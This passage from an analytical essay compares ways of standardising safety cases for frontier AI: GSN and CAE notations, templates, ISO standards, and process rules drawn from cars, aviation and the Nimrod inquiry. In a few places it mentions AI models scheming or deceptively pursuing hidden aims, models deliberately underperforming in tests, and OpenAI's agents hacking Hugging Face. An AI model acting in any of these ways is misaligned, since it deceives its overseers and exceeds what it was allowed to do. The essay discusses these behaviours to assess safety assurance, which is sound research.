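    Claim: the developer would notice it within D days
    Claim: the developer would stop it within R more days
    Claim: the attack would do only acceptable damage
           in D + R days
```

The evidence in the template mainly concerns the first two claims. The third is probably the hardest to support, since nobody knows how quickly an unknown kind of attack would cause damage. R may also have no upper limit if the developer has released the model for download. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline, and that its safety case may need more foresight.

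The paper aims to make implicit safety arguments explicit, but the template leaves the most doubtful step in this branch implicit. The paper does explain the reasoning in prose, and it presents the template only as a proof of concept. Adding a node would also be easy. Without one, though, the diagrams would be harder to compare. A developer that would notice a new attack in an hour and one that would take six months could both submit evidence of monitoring under C2.2, and their diagrams would look the same.

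### A GSN case study from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, where GSN originated, also drew their own argument. Its top goal is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this into two hazardous events: the system having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones.

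The case study bases the argument under each event on the controls that the developer applies during development, at deployment and after deployment. The cyber template mostly concerns what a finished model can do, whereas this case study also covers how the developer made the system, in line with its position that a safety case should cover a system's whole life.

The paper's example of reducing risk from CBRN capabilities shows the kind of work such a diagram would refer to. One cause of the risk is that the model's training data includes information relevant to these weapons, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback. Because this is imperfect, it adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to accept the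 remaining risks. One is that training on human feedback can make the model more inclined to flatter its users.

The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, including a method for filtering training data and a tool for auditing models. Different teams obtained these results on different systems, so the diagram isn't a safety case for any particular model. The case study also explains the symbols for incomplete goals and evidence. It therefore shows where evidence would go, but not how much would be enough.

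Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used deliberative alignment to reduce the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The result would fit well in the safety case's branch on deceptive alignment. But the top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophe, and a rate just under 1% could still mean a great many incidents if people use the system millions of times a day. The developer would need a further argument about how serious those incidents could be.

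Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, had earlier led *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Feakins and colleagues cite it to support safety cases that follow a system throughout its life and analyse both the whole system and its components. They also name it as one of the frameworks that future argument patterns for large language models could build on. Such a whole-system case would be hard to compare with the cyber template, even if both used the same notation, because the template would correspond to only one part of it.

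### A catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence

Each of these proposals starts from a particular risk. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to create a more general approach. Most of them work at Data61, part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They argue that without standard categories, safety claims from different organisations are "incomparable", because one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's. They propose a set of categories for each of the three parts of CAE.

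| Part | Categories |
|---|---|
| Claims | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Arguments | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, model-based |

Lee and colleagues also classify the logic that connects the parts as deductive, inductive, abductive, statistical or analogical. Abductive reasoning means inferring the best available explanation for an observation.

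The catalogue makes some features of the cyber template easier to see. The claim that a system can't help a novice find vulnerabilities is presumably capability-based. The exercise scores are empirical evidence, and the opinions about whether the exercises resemble real attacks are expert-driven. A reader comparing two safety cases labelled this way could quickly see where one developer relied on expert opinion and the other ran an experiment.

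The labels are less useful beyond that. Lee and colleagues say that the categories overlap and that a real claim may legitimately belong to several. This is sensible for describing arguments, but it means two developers could label the same claim differently without either being wrong. The label "empirical" also covers both an afternoon of prompting and a six-month trial. The catalogue gives developers common names for kinds of evidence, which makes their claims somewhat more comparable in meaning, but it doesn't grade the evidence.

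The paper also distinguishes templates from patterns, though not in the same way as the GSN standard. For Lee and colleagues, a template is a blueprint for a whole safety case, while a pattern is a reusable fragment that deals with one recurring problem. They provide four patterns, for these situations:

- The developer discovers what the system can do only by testing it.
- There is no agreed right answer against which to judge the system.
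- The system keeps changing after release.
- The decision depends on whether a risk falls below a threshold.

The pattern for tasks that lack right answers differs most from the cyber template's argument. Lee and colleagues apply it to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. If experienced officials would disagree about the best bid, the developer can't simply count the system's mistakes. It might instead argue that the system does no worse than the existing process. Lee and colleagues note that such baselines are often human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Two developers could therefore both claim "no worse than the current process" even if one of those processes was far worse than the other.

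The pattern for changing systems addresses a problem for firms that build on someone else's model. The model's developer may update it without telling them, after which their safety case describes a product that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues propose connecting safety claims to live measurements, so that the case changes along with the system. They also imagine three pieces of software around the case:

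- A **builder** would help developers assemble the case and would update it after each round of testing.
- A **validator** would help a government body or accredited outsider check that the case is complete and consistent, and that the evidence is authentic.
- A **registry** would store approved cases so that oversight bodies could compare systems.

The registry is the most direct attempt in any of these proposals to make comparison part of the design. It would help a regulator find two cases and put them side by side, but whether the regulator could judge between them would still depend on the claims in each case.

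### Four top claims side by side

Those claims vary considerably, even among researchers who read and cite one another's work. For example, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) sketches safety cases for scheming. A reader commenting on *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, an online post about that work, quotes the claim "Deployment does not pose unacceptable risk within its 1 year lifetime". The commenter asks whether the developer will withdraw or update the system after a year, or whether the limit is there to make the argument manageable, and the answer would affect what the developer is promising.

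The table compares that claim with the top claims in three of the other proposals.

| Proposal | Harm covered | Risk allowed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early inability sketch | An event with 1,000 or more deaths | Below one in ten million per year | Until the system passes a stated margin of improvement |
| Cyber template | Cyber harm, as part of a wider claim | Anything short of "unacceptable" | Until new risks or a changed context require a revision |
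| Scheming sketch | Harm from deployment | Anything short of "unacceptable" | One year |
| GSN case study | "Catastrophic impact" | None, if read literally | Development, deployment and afterwards |

The GSN case study appears to make the boldest claim, because it allows for no catastrophe at all. But the case study also discusses at length the residual risk that a developer can't remove, so the claim isn't meant to be absolute. A reader who had only the four sentences might still conclude that the GSN system was the safest, even though the difference was entirely in the wording.

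Translating all four into GSN would put each claim in a rectangle at the top of the page but would not remove the differences between them.

### How far developers have adopted safety cases

GSN is well established in some older industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. AI developers have no comparable convention. AISI announced its safety case work in August 2024 and published the cyber template that November, but its researchers still listed the choice of notation as an open problem in February 2025.

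When AISI published the cyber template, it also called on organisations to start applying such templates to real systems. According to AISI, Google DeepMind was then proposing to use safety cases for future systems, and Anthropic had said that safety case methods inspired an update to its policy, though neither statement amounts to publishing a case.

None of the proposals described above is a complete safety case, in GSN or CAE, for a frontier model that a company has released. Several titles in Feakins and colleagues' illustrative list of research on AI safety cases contain the word "sketch", "template" or "example", such as Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (ASL-4 is one of the safety levels in Anthropic's policy). Feakins and colleagues add that none of the work they cite on these safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves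 so quickly.

OpenAI took a more definite step after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

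The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures to improve training data, contain and monitor models, and keep reliable records of their actions. It also reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or its public release.

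The cyber template supports a decision about whether to deploy a model, while OpenAI's guidelines concern whether it is safe to continue training one. If OpenAI wrote a safety case for a training run and a competitor wrote one for a product launch, the two could use the same symbols but share almost no claims, which would make them hard to compare.

The guidelines are also closer to a list of good practices than to an argument. A developer could use the practices as evidence in a safety case but would still have to explain why they make a particular training run safe enough.

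Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced "new processes such as safety cases" and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Buhl and colleagues recommend review by an independent third party, which is more demanding than review by a company's own advisory group.

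The post also suggests which types of argument OpenAI's cases would contain. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring. As the model gains broader access, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important. In the terms Clymer and colleagues introduced, the case during training is mainly a control argument, and the case for broader access adds a trustworthiness argument.

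This is roughly the change that AISI expected as systems became more capable. The change also means that the best-developed CAE template, which argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, covers only part of what such a case would need. A developer arguing from control would have to show that its safeguards work against its particular model. It could draw that argument in CAE too, but few of the boxes would match those in another developer's inability case.

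## The case for standardising the notation and documents while leaving the process free

On the first of the three views, readers could compare developers' safety claims if every frontier developer wrote its safety cases in GSN or CAE, stored them as SACM files, and included the same parts, from the scope of the case to the limits of each test. Each developer would still decide how to train its model, which tests to run and how to organise its staff.

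Nobody seems to have argued for exactly this position on frontier AI. Lee and colleagues come closest, since they want standard categories and templates partly to make claims from different organisations comparable. But they don't argue for leaving the process free, and they suggest that their validator could check alignment with ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Buhl and colleagues do want developers to choose their own methods, but they recommend templates and cross-industry standards to make safety cases easier to write rather than to compare. A full case for the position has to draw on medical devices and air traffic control, where engineers have debated this for longer.

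### A proposal from medical devices

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient's body. In the United States, pumps from many manufacturers failed at an alarming rate, even though several international standards governed how companies developed them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by strongly recommending that manufacturers submit an assurance case for each new pump. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues proposed going further by replacing the existing process standards with an assurance case template for each type of product (*Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, 2015).

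Their main reason was that a good process doesn't guarantee a good product. If a manufacturer follows a process standard, the regulator learns, at best, about pumps made that way in general, not about that particular pump. A template would make the manufacturer argue about the pump itself.

This is the clearest argument for the position in any industry, but the proposed template also includes a complete argument, examples of evidence and criteria for accepting that evidence. Some of those criteria concern the manufacturer's process. Infusion pumps are also similar enough to share a template, whereas Buhl and colleagues describe frontier AI systems as varied and lacking standard designs. Wassyng and colleagues called their paper a first step and said much work remained to show the idea was feasible.

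### Keeping up with the technology

A process standard records what counted as good practice when it was written. Penny, Eaton and colleagues argued in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (2001) that such rules go out of date as practice improves and may eventually prevent companies from adopting better methods. Wassyng and colleagues make the same argument about rules for medical devices. Buhl and colleagues apply it to frontier AI, where they also expect good rules to be hard to write.

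For example, a standard might require testers to spend 200 hours typing prompts into a chatbot. That could be a sensible rule until the developer builds a model that works unattended for a day with its own tools. The 200 hours of testing might then miss most of what the model can do, but the developer would still have to pay for them.

Standards bodies can be slow to revise their standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE published the first edition of its assurance case standard in 2011 and the second in 2022. The delay probably did little harm, because "claim" and "evidence" mean much the same as they did in 2011. Detailed rules for testing AI models would be badly out of date after eleven years.

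This is a good argument against detailed process rules, but a weaker one against general rules. A requirement that outsiders review the tests would still make sense after the 200-hour rule had become useless. If only the notation and documents were standardised, a reader could find the corresponding parts in a safety case from 2026 and one from 2031, but wouldn't know whether the testing was equally good.

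### Different methods, some of them secret

Suppose one developer removes dangerous biology from its training data, while another leaves it in and blocks dangerous requests with a filter. A process standard built around either method would create pointless work for the other developer. Penny and colleagues make this point about air traffic systems, and add that whoever invents a new design is better placed than the regulator to make it safe. Buhl and colleagues think this is probably also true of frontier AI. Most of the expertise is in the companies, and some of it would be hard to convey to a regulator even if the law required them to share it.

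Commercial secrecy is another reason to standardise the notation and documents but not the process, although this part of the argument is a reconstruction. Developers guard their training methods, and they would have to reveal a lot about them to prove that they had followed a detailed process. With a common notation, they can be more selective about what they reveal. GSN has module interfaces for this purpose, and Wei and colleagues describe a finer-grained version in SACM, where an author can expose chosen parts of the argument, the evidence or the vocabulary.

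But if both developers publish only their top claims, a customer cannot tell which claims have better support. An auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement could read both arguments in full. The public could compare only the form of the claims, and would have to trust a few people's judgement of their strength.

### Setting the goal and leaving the route open

A theory of regulation also supports this position. Penny and colleagues, who worked for the UK Civil Aviation Authority and for Adelard, explain it using the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling off and leaves the method open.

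The choice between a prescriptive rule and a goal-based one affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. If someone climbs over the rail and falls, an owner who followed the prescriptive rule has done what it required, and the blame shifts to whoever wrote it. Under the goal-based rule, the owner is responsible for making sure that the rail is enough. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) also describes Europe's move from rule lists to safety cases in terms of who is responsible.

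The difficulty is that one owner may build a rail, another may plant a thick hedge and a third may hire a guard. Penny and colleagues wanted the regulator to ensure "parity of assurance" between different approaches by setting limits on which arguments and evidence it would accept. They illustrated this with SW01, a set of draft rules for the software in ground-based air traffic systems:

- **Rigour:** five levels set how deep and rigorous the argument and evidence must be, depending mainly on how dangerous a software failure would be.
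- **Direct evidence:** the company supports each claim with evidence about the software itself, such as test results.
- **Backing evidence:** the company also shows that the direct evidence is credible.
- **Second argument:** at the higher levels, the regulator expects another, independent argument for the same claim.

An AI regulator could adopt much of this approach. A model's score on hacking exercises would be direct evidence, and a record of how the testers tried to elicit its abilities would be backing evidence. The regulator could require more of both for more dangerous models without choosing the exercises or the elicitation methods.

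If this worked, it would make the strength of safety claims somewhat comparable, a result the other arguments for the position don't support. But the comparability would come from the regulator's decision about how much evidence is enough, which a common notation doesn't settle. That decision was difficult even for air traffic software. Penny and colleagues thought the level of rigour should also depend on factors such as the novelty of the design and the number of subcontractors, but they couldn't find an acceptable way to describe this in the rules.

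SW01 didn't leave the process entirely free either. Companies were meant to use it with a broader method for finding hazards and deciding which functions mattered for safety, such as the one in the engineering standard IEC 61508. Gaétan Caron told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Canada's rules for wells similarly combined some prescriptive elements with a growing duty on the operator to prove its own solution safe.

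It is also unclear whether goal-based rules make systems safer. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, examined whether empirical evidence supported preferring them to prescriptive rules and reached no definitive conclusion.

### Finding the missing step

Kelly complains that safety cases often contain hundreds of pages of analysis but barely explain how it supports the conclusion. If cases share a structure, an auditor knows where to look for that explanation. If five developers' cases each have a branch about someone stealing the model, the auditor is likely to notice when the sixth has none.

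Wassyng and colleagues add that regulators can't get better at spotting flaws if every safety case has its own structure. They had in mind the FDA, which evaluates thousands of submissions a year. An AI regulator would see far fewer, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so it would learn more slowly. That makes it more important that experience with one safety case carries over to the next.

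Kelly, who helped create GSN, says companies that adopted it found that everyone involved understood the argument better and agreed on an approach sooner. He was reporting the companies' experience, not a controlled comparison. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) also calls for arguments that everyone with a stake in the case can understand. But an engineer and a regulator may understand one safety case better without being able to compare it with another.

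A notation can also make an argument look more complete than it is. Wassyng and colleagues criticise an example from the GSN community's own website, in which the author divides the top goal into two sub-goals without explaining the division, and a strategy lower down only repeats what the arrows already show. They propose adding an element, marked R for "reasoning", in which the author has to explain why the sub-goals are enough to establish the goal. They say GSN's early developers intended authors to supply this reasoning, so the fault lies mainly in how people use the notation.

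If the argument is right, standardising the notation and documents would make safety cases comparable in form and, to a small extent, in strength, with or without the new element. An auditor can tell that a case with an unexplained gap is weaker than the same case with the gap properly filled. But if two different cases have no visible gaps, the auditor needs some other way to judge which is stronger.

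### Safety cases that software can read

SACM's stated aims are standardisation and interoperability. Wei and colleagues expect that storing safety cases as data will also let software check them, combine them and generate reports from them. They describe a project called DEIS, in which engineers linked a machine's assurance case to models that changed with its sensor readings. When the models changed, software re-evaluated the case to check whether the machine was still safe to operate.

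*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) surveys related research. One group built SACM into Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify a case's logical consistency. Gallina and colleagues proposed a partly automated way to find the parts of a case that a change to the system affects. This could be very useful for AI, because after a developer retrained its model, the software could mark every claim that relied on tests of the old version.

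A regulator with SACM files from several developers could also search them for shared evidence, although this is again a reconstruction. Suppose researchers discover that a popular set of hacking exercises has faulty scoring. If the files identified their evidence in the same way, a search could find every safety case that relied on those exercises in seconds, whereas someone would have to read every safety case if they were written in prose.

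Software might eventually help judge the arguments as well. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) works towards having language models review GSN cases automatically. OMG's draft changes for SACM 2.4 would let one file hold several conflicting assessments of a case, so that a regulator could record its disagreement with the developer's reviewer. They would also add weights for how strongly one part of an argument supports another. Two developers could assign the same weight for different reasons, though, so the weights wouldn't be comparable without an agreed method for choosing them.

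Machine-readable files would make it possible to compare the form of safety cases on a much larger scale than a human reader could manage. They could also help in comparing what the cases mean if developers used a common vocabulary. But a logical consistency check won't reveal that the testers gave up too early.

### An agreement that could come first

The last argument is tactical, and is also a reconstruction. Rival developers would probably find it easier to agree on what symbols mean than on how long to test for biological risks. No developer gains or loses much from the choice of symbols, whereas a testing requirement could delay one company's release by months and leave another's unaffected. Using a common form might also help developers see where they still needed to agree, for example if they each defined "low-skilled attacker" differently in the same field.

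The history of the notations offers some support, since GSN's users agreed on a standard and the creators of GSN and CAE then cooperated on SACM. But the first GSN standard was an easy agreement and still took four years, from 2007 to 2011, which is a long time in AI.

There is also a risk that standardisation stops at notation and documents, because companies and governments may feel less pressure to agree on anything harder once every developer publishes a case in the approved format. UML set a precedent in software modelling by standardising the notation for designs while leaving the process open. Standardising the format would at first make safety cases comparable only in form. Comparing their meaning and strength would depend on later agreements.

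### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires

Part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is the existing standard closest to this position, and is meant partly to make assurance cases more comparable. It covers any property of any system, so a developer could apply it to a frontier model today. The table lists its main requirements and what they leave open.

| Subject | What the standard requires | What the developer can still choose |
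|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A claim together with its supporting argument | What the claim is |
| Terms | A mechanism to help ensure that each identifier has a clear definition, is a declared parameter or is a generally accepted term | Which definition to use |
| Evidence | The item itself, its range of application, its uncertainty and any assumptions | How much evidence to provide, and how good |
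| Introduction | A narrative report whose stated goal matches the main claim | How much detail to include |
| Layout | A mapping between the case and the structure in the standard | The notation, or whether to use a diagram at all |
| Development | Nothing about which life-cycle standard to follow | How to build and test the system |

The mapping resolves disagreements over notation, because one developer can use GSN, another CAE and a third ordinary prose, as long as each provides a key showing where the standard parts are. Two cases can therefore be comparable in form without a common notation, which weakens the argument for imposing one.

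The evidence requirements go slightly further. Under "uncertainty", ISO/IEC/IEEE includes both the accuracy of a measurement and the credibility of its source, such as whether the people behind it were competent. A developer that reported a test score would have to address both. This could help a reader judge the strength of the evidence, but a developer could meet the requirement by writing that the score's accuracy was unknown.

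The standard does little to make the meaning of safety claims comparable. One of its sample claims is that the probability of a certain hazard is below one in a thousand per year. Another is that a safety panel considers all hazards "appropriately managed". Since the standard doesn't restrict the top-level claim, one developer could conform by using the first kind of claim and a competitor by using the second. The second kind reports the panel's opinion rather than the risk itself, so it could be true of a dangerous system if the panel were complacent.

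ISO/IEC/IEEE also expects authors to write for particular audiences, and notes that a case for regulators may differ from a case for service developers even for the same system. A reader comparing two companies would first need to check that both had written for the same kind of audience.

An industry can build on this general structure. Guidance from ISO (2025) bases an assurance case framework for health software on 15026-2 and other standards, partly to help manufacturers give hospitals the information they need to manage risks. AI developers could do something similar, but would have to agree on the AI-specific content themselves.

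### Do templates turn into box-ticking?

A company can work through a safety case template as a checklist without caring whether the work is any good. The same complaint is often made about process standards, and Wassyng and colleagues list it among the faults of the standards they want to replace. Kelly lists ten headings that a safety case report typically contains, from "Scope" to "Conclusions", and warns that a company can have a document called a safety case without having a compelling argument that the system is safe. Wassyng and colleagues also worry that developers who copy parts of old cases may not understand the argument they are copying.

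Defenders of templates can reply that templates make omissions easier to see. If a developer leaves an awkward subject out of a long prose report, readers may not notice, but in a template it has to write something or leave a visible gap. ISO/IEC/IEEE classes a case as incomplete if its main field contains an "undeveloped argument", meaning a placeholder for an argument that the author hasn't yet supplied.

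The reply works well when developers would otherwise say nothing, but less well when they give vague answers. Suppose a template includes the question "How did testers try to bring out the model's abilities?" and three developers respond as follows.

| Response | Would software flag it? | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Yes | The developer may not have tried |
| "We followed industry best practice" | No | Almost nothing |
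| "Four biologists spent 30 days with a version trained not to refuse" | No | Roughly how hard the testers tried |

A human reader who saw the three answers together would probably notice how empty the second one was. That is an advantage of a common template, because the same sentence could easily go unnoticed in a report read on its own. But the advantage depends on someone reading the answers, and a reviewer with a deadline may check only that every box has text in it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate safety cases might sometimes pass review because reviewing them is subjective.

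The template that Wassyng and colleagues propose would deal with the second answer by including criteria for acceptable evidence. For instance, it could require the developer to report the number of testers, their qualifications and the hours they spent. This would make box-ticking harder without dictating the process, as long as the template set no minimum number of hours.

Templates also can't reveal gaps in their own questions. If a template doesn't ask whether the model might deliberately do badly in tests, all three developers could submit complete documents that never mention the possibility. A shared template might even make such an omission more likely, because developers who would otherwise have listed the dangers themselves could all rely on the same list.

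A finished template also doesn't show when the developer filled it in. Wassyng and colleagues observe that too many companies seem to write their assurance cases only to convince a regulator, during or after development, even though engineers have to design safety in from the start. Feakins and colleagues likewise want a safety case to cover a system's whole life. ISO/IEC/IEEE recommends this too, but doesn't require it. One developer could use its safety case to decide whether to train a model, another could write one in the week before release, and the finished documents could look the same.

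## The case for standardising the development process as well

People who favour standardising the development process as well think the value of a safety case depends largely on when and how the developer produced it, which a reader often can't tell from the finished document. They think developers' claims are comparable only if the developers followed a common process, whichever notation they use.

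Feakins and colleagues make a large part of this argument for frontier AI. They focus mainly on making systems safer and say little about comparing them. They therefore give reasons for a shared process but do not conclude that it would make claims comparable.

### The form of the method without the work

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear plants, aircraft and cars have them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind those safety cases. A developer that adopts only the name and the diagram can't cite those industries' track record as support.

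Feakins and colleagues find that research on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision whether to release a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, tie a safety case to a "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineers call a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but as one step among many.

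Suppose two developers each find that their model gives no useful help with biological weapons. The first removed dangerous material from the training data and tested the model after each stage of training. The second has no idea why its model scored so low. Their test results are identical, but the first developer has some reason to expect its model to stay harmless on prompts the testers didn't think of. Readers need to know how each developer worked to see that the first developer's claim has better support.

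The dispute also covers arguments about the companies themselves. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues at AISI as implying that arguments about an organisation and its training culture matter only for systems with low capability. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because careless staff have more opportunity to cause a catastrophe when their company's model is very capable and opaque.

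### Hazard logs, requirements and integrity levels

The shared process would begin with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

A hazard log is the running record of this work. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a project team starts the log once it has defined the system and begun to look for hazards. The team may close an entry but should not delete it, and it keeps the log for the system's whole life. The log is also meant to be the main source for the safety case. An AI developer's log might contain an entry like this:

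| Date | Hazard 12: model helps someone make a biological weapon |
|---|---|
| January | Team opens the entry because the planned training data includes papers on altering viruses |
| February | Team adds a requirement to remove those papers before training |
| June | Testers find that the model still knows some of the methods |
| July | Team adds a requirement to block related requests after release |
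| August | Risk owner accepts the remaining risk |

The February and July entries are derived safety requirements, which engineers work out from a particular hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* calls for such requirements early enough to influence the design, and for a record of why they are appropriate. *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* describes a helicopter project that wrote a preliminary safety case, in GSN, for the same reason. Changing the architecture would have become far more expensive once the team had frozen the design and started making components. Similarly, an AI developer that finds dangerous material in the training data after training may have to retrain the model to get rid of it.

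Feakins and colleagues count derived requirements among the hardest parts of a safety case for advanced AI. In other industries, engineers can start from established regulations and standards, but few exist for frontier AI.

The third tool is the safety integrity level (SIL), which specifies how far engineers must reduce a risk. Suppose a chemical tank without an automatic shut-off would have a fatal overflow about once in 10 years, and the company and its regulator will tolerate one in 5,000 years. The shut-off has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. In IEC 61508, factors between 100 and 1,000 correspond to SIL 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the standard recommends more rigorous methods at higher levels.

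Feakins and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels may be equivalent to safety integrity levels (SILs). But each company defines its own levels, while SILs usually come from an industry standard.

### What a level means in the car industry

Feakins and colleagues point to ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It is the best example of how a required level of rigour can make claims comparable. Car makers rate each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen, and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Risks below level A need only ordinary quality management.

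The table shows how the level changes for an illustrative steering fault that could kill someone.

| Steering fault | Severity (1–3) | Exposure (1–4) | Difficulty of control (1–3) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could happen on almost any drive, and few drivers could correct it | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Same fault, but more than nine in ten drivers could correct it | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Few drivers could correct it, but it matters in under 1% of driving | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

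The level then determines how carefully the company has to work. At level D, for instance, ISO 26262 strongly recommends a stricter measure of how thoroughly tests cover the software, and a company that uses other methods has to explain why. Someone independent of the department that developed the system has to assess its safety. The company also has to write a safety case, so the process requirements supplement the argument.

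If two suppliers both say that they developed their steering software to ASIL D, a car maker can therefore infer that both designed it for the same class of risk, and that both either used the recommended methods or justified the alternatives. This gives the two claims a similar meaning and makes their strength more comparable. The car maker would learn much less if each supplier said only that its software was "acceptably safe".

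Standards like this focus on process partly because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. For random hardware failures at level D, ISO 26262 gives a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e<sup>−λt</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, testers need this chance to be at most 5% when λ equals the target, so λt must be at least about 3. They would have to run the system for about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure.

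Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from data on the components. Software doesn't wear out, so ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for it and relies on the rigour of the development process. An AI developer that claimed a yearly risk of catastrophe below one in ten million would also find it hard to demonstrate that rate by testing.

The comparison between suppliers is still imperfect. Companies use judgement to rate a hazard, and a difference of one point on any scale can change the level. A high level also shows only that a supplier worked carefully, not that its software contains few faults, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs. ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so the car industry needed another standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. Much of the risk from frontier AI is of this second kind. For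 example, a model that explains how to attack a power grid may be answering questions well, as its developer trained it to do.

### The Nimrod safety case

Supporters of a common process can point to the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined why a safety case completed the year before the fire had failed to prevent it.

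The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team produced the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In the later speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the work had generated a lot of paper describing the aircraft as "safe" when it plainly wasn't.

The people involved had identified the danger from the duct as hazard H73 but hadn't assessed it properly. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73. The company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left this way when it handed over its work in 2004. The project team didn't read the company's reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work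 without reading any of the reports.

Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In November 2004 a similar duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The Nimrod team instead produced "paper safety", meaning documents that confirm a system is safe without making it any safer.

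Haddon-Cave's executive summary doesn't mention GSN or any other notation, so it doesn't show whether the Nimrod team used GSN. Other RAF teams did. The UK government's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) has an annex explaining the symbols. But a diagram wouldn't have fixed the main faults in the Nimrod case. Someone could have drawn "H73 is tolerable" as a valid GSN goal and cited a report that nobody had read as support.

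The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual on safety cases for military aircraft, puts rigorous thinking by a team of experts ahead of notation. Its own example uses the principles of GSN but is drawn in PowerPoint. The manual also warns against "apologetic" safety cases, in which a team makes the best argument it can from the evidence it already has. It describes this as a particular danger when a team starts the case late in development or, as with the Nimrod, long after the aircraft has entered service.

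Even so, the Nimrod is an awkward example for advocates of a standard process, because the project already had a process to follow. The project team ignored its safety management plan, and QinetiQ gave its approval contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. In his speech, Haddon-Cave listed "audits of process only" and "compliance-only exercises" among the faults of the military's safety case regime. More rules would have done little good unless someone with enough time and independence had checked the work itself. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes the budget pressures of those years, which made such checking less likely. The defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20%.

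Haddon-Cave recommended creating an independent airworthiness authority and renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The new name was one of the four it rejected.

### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

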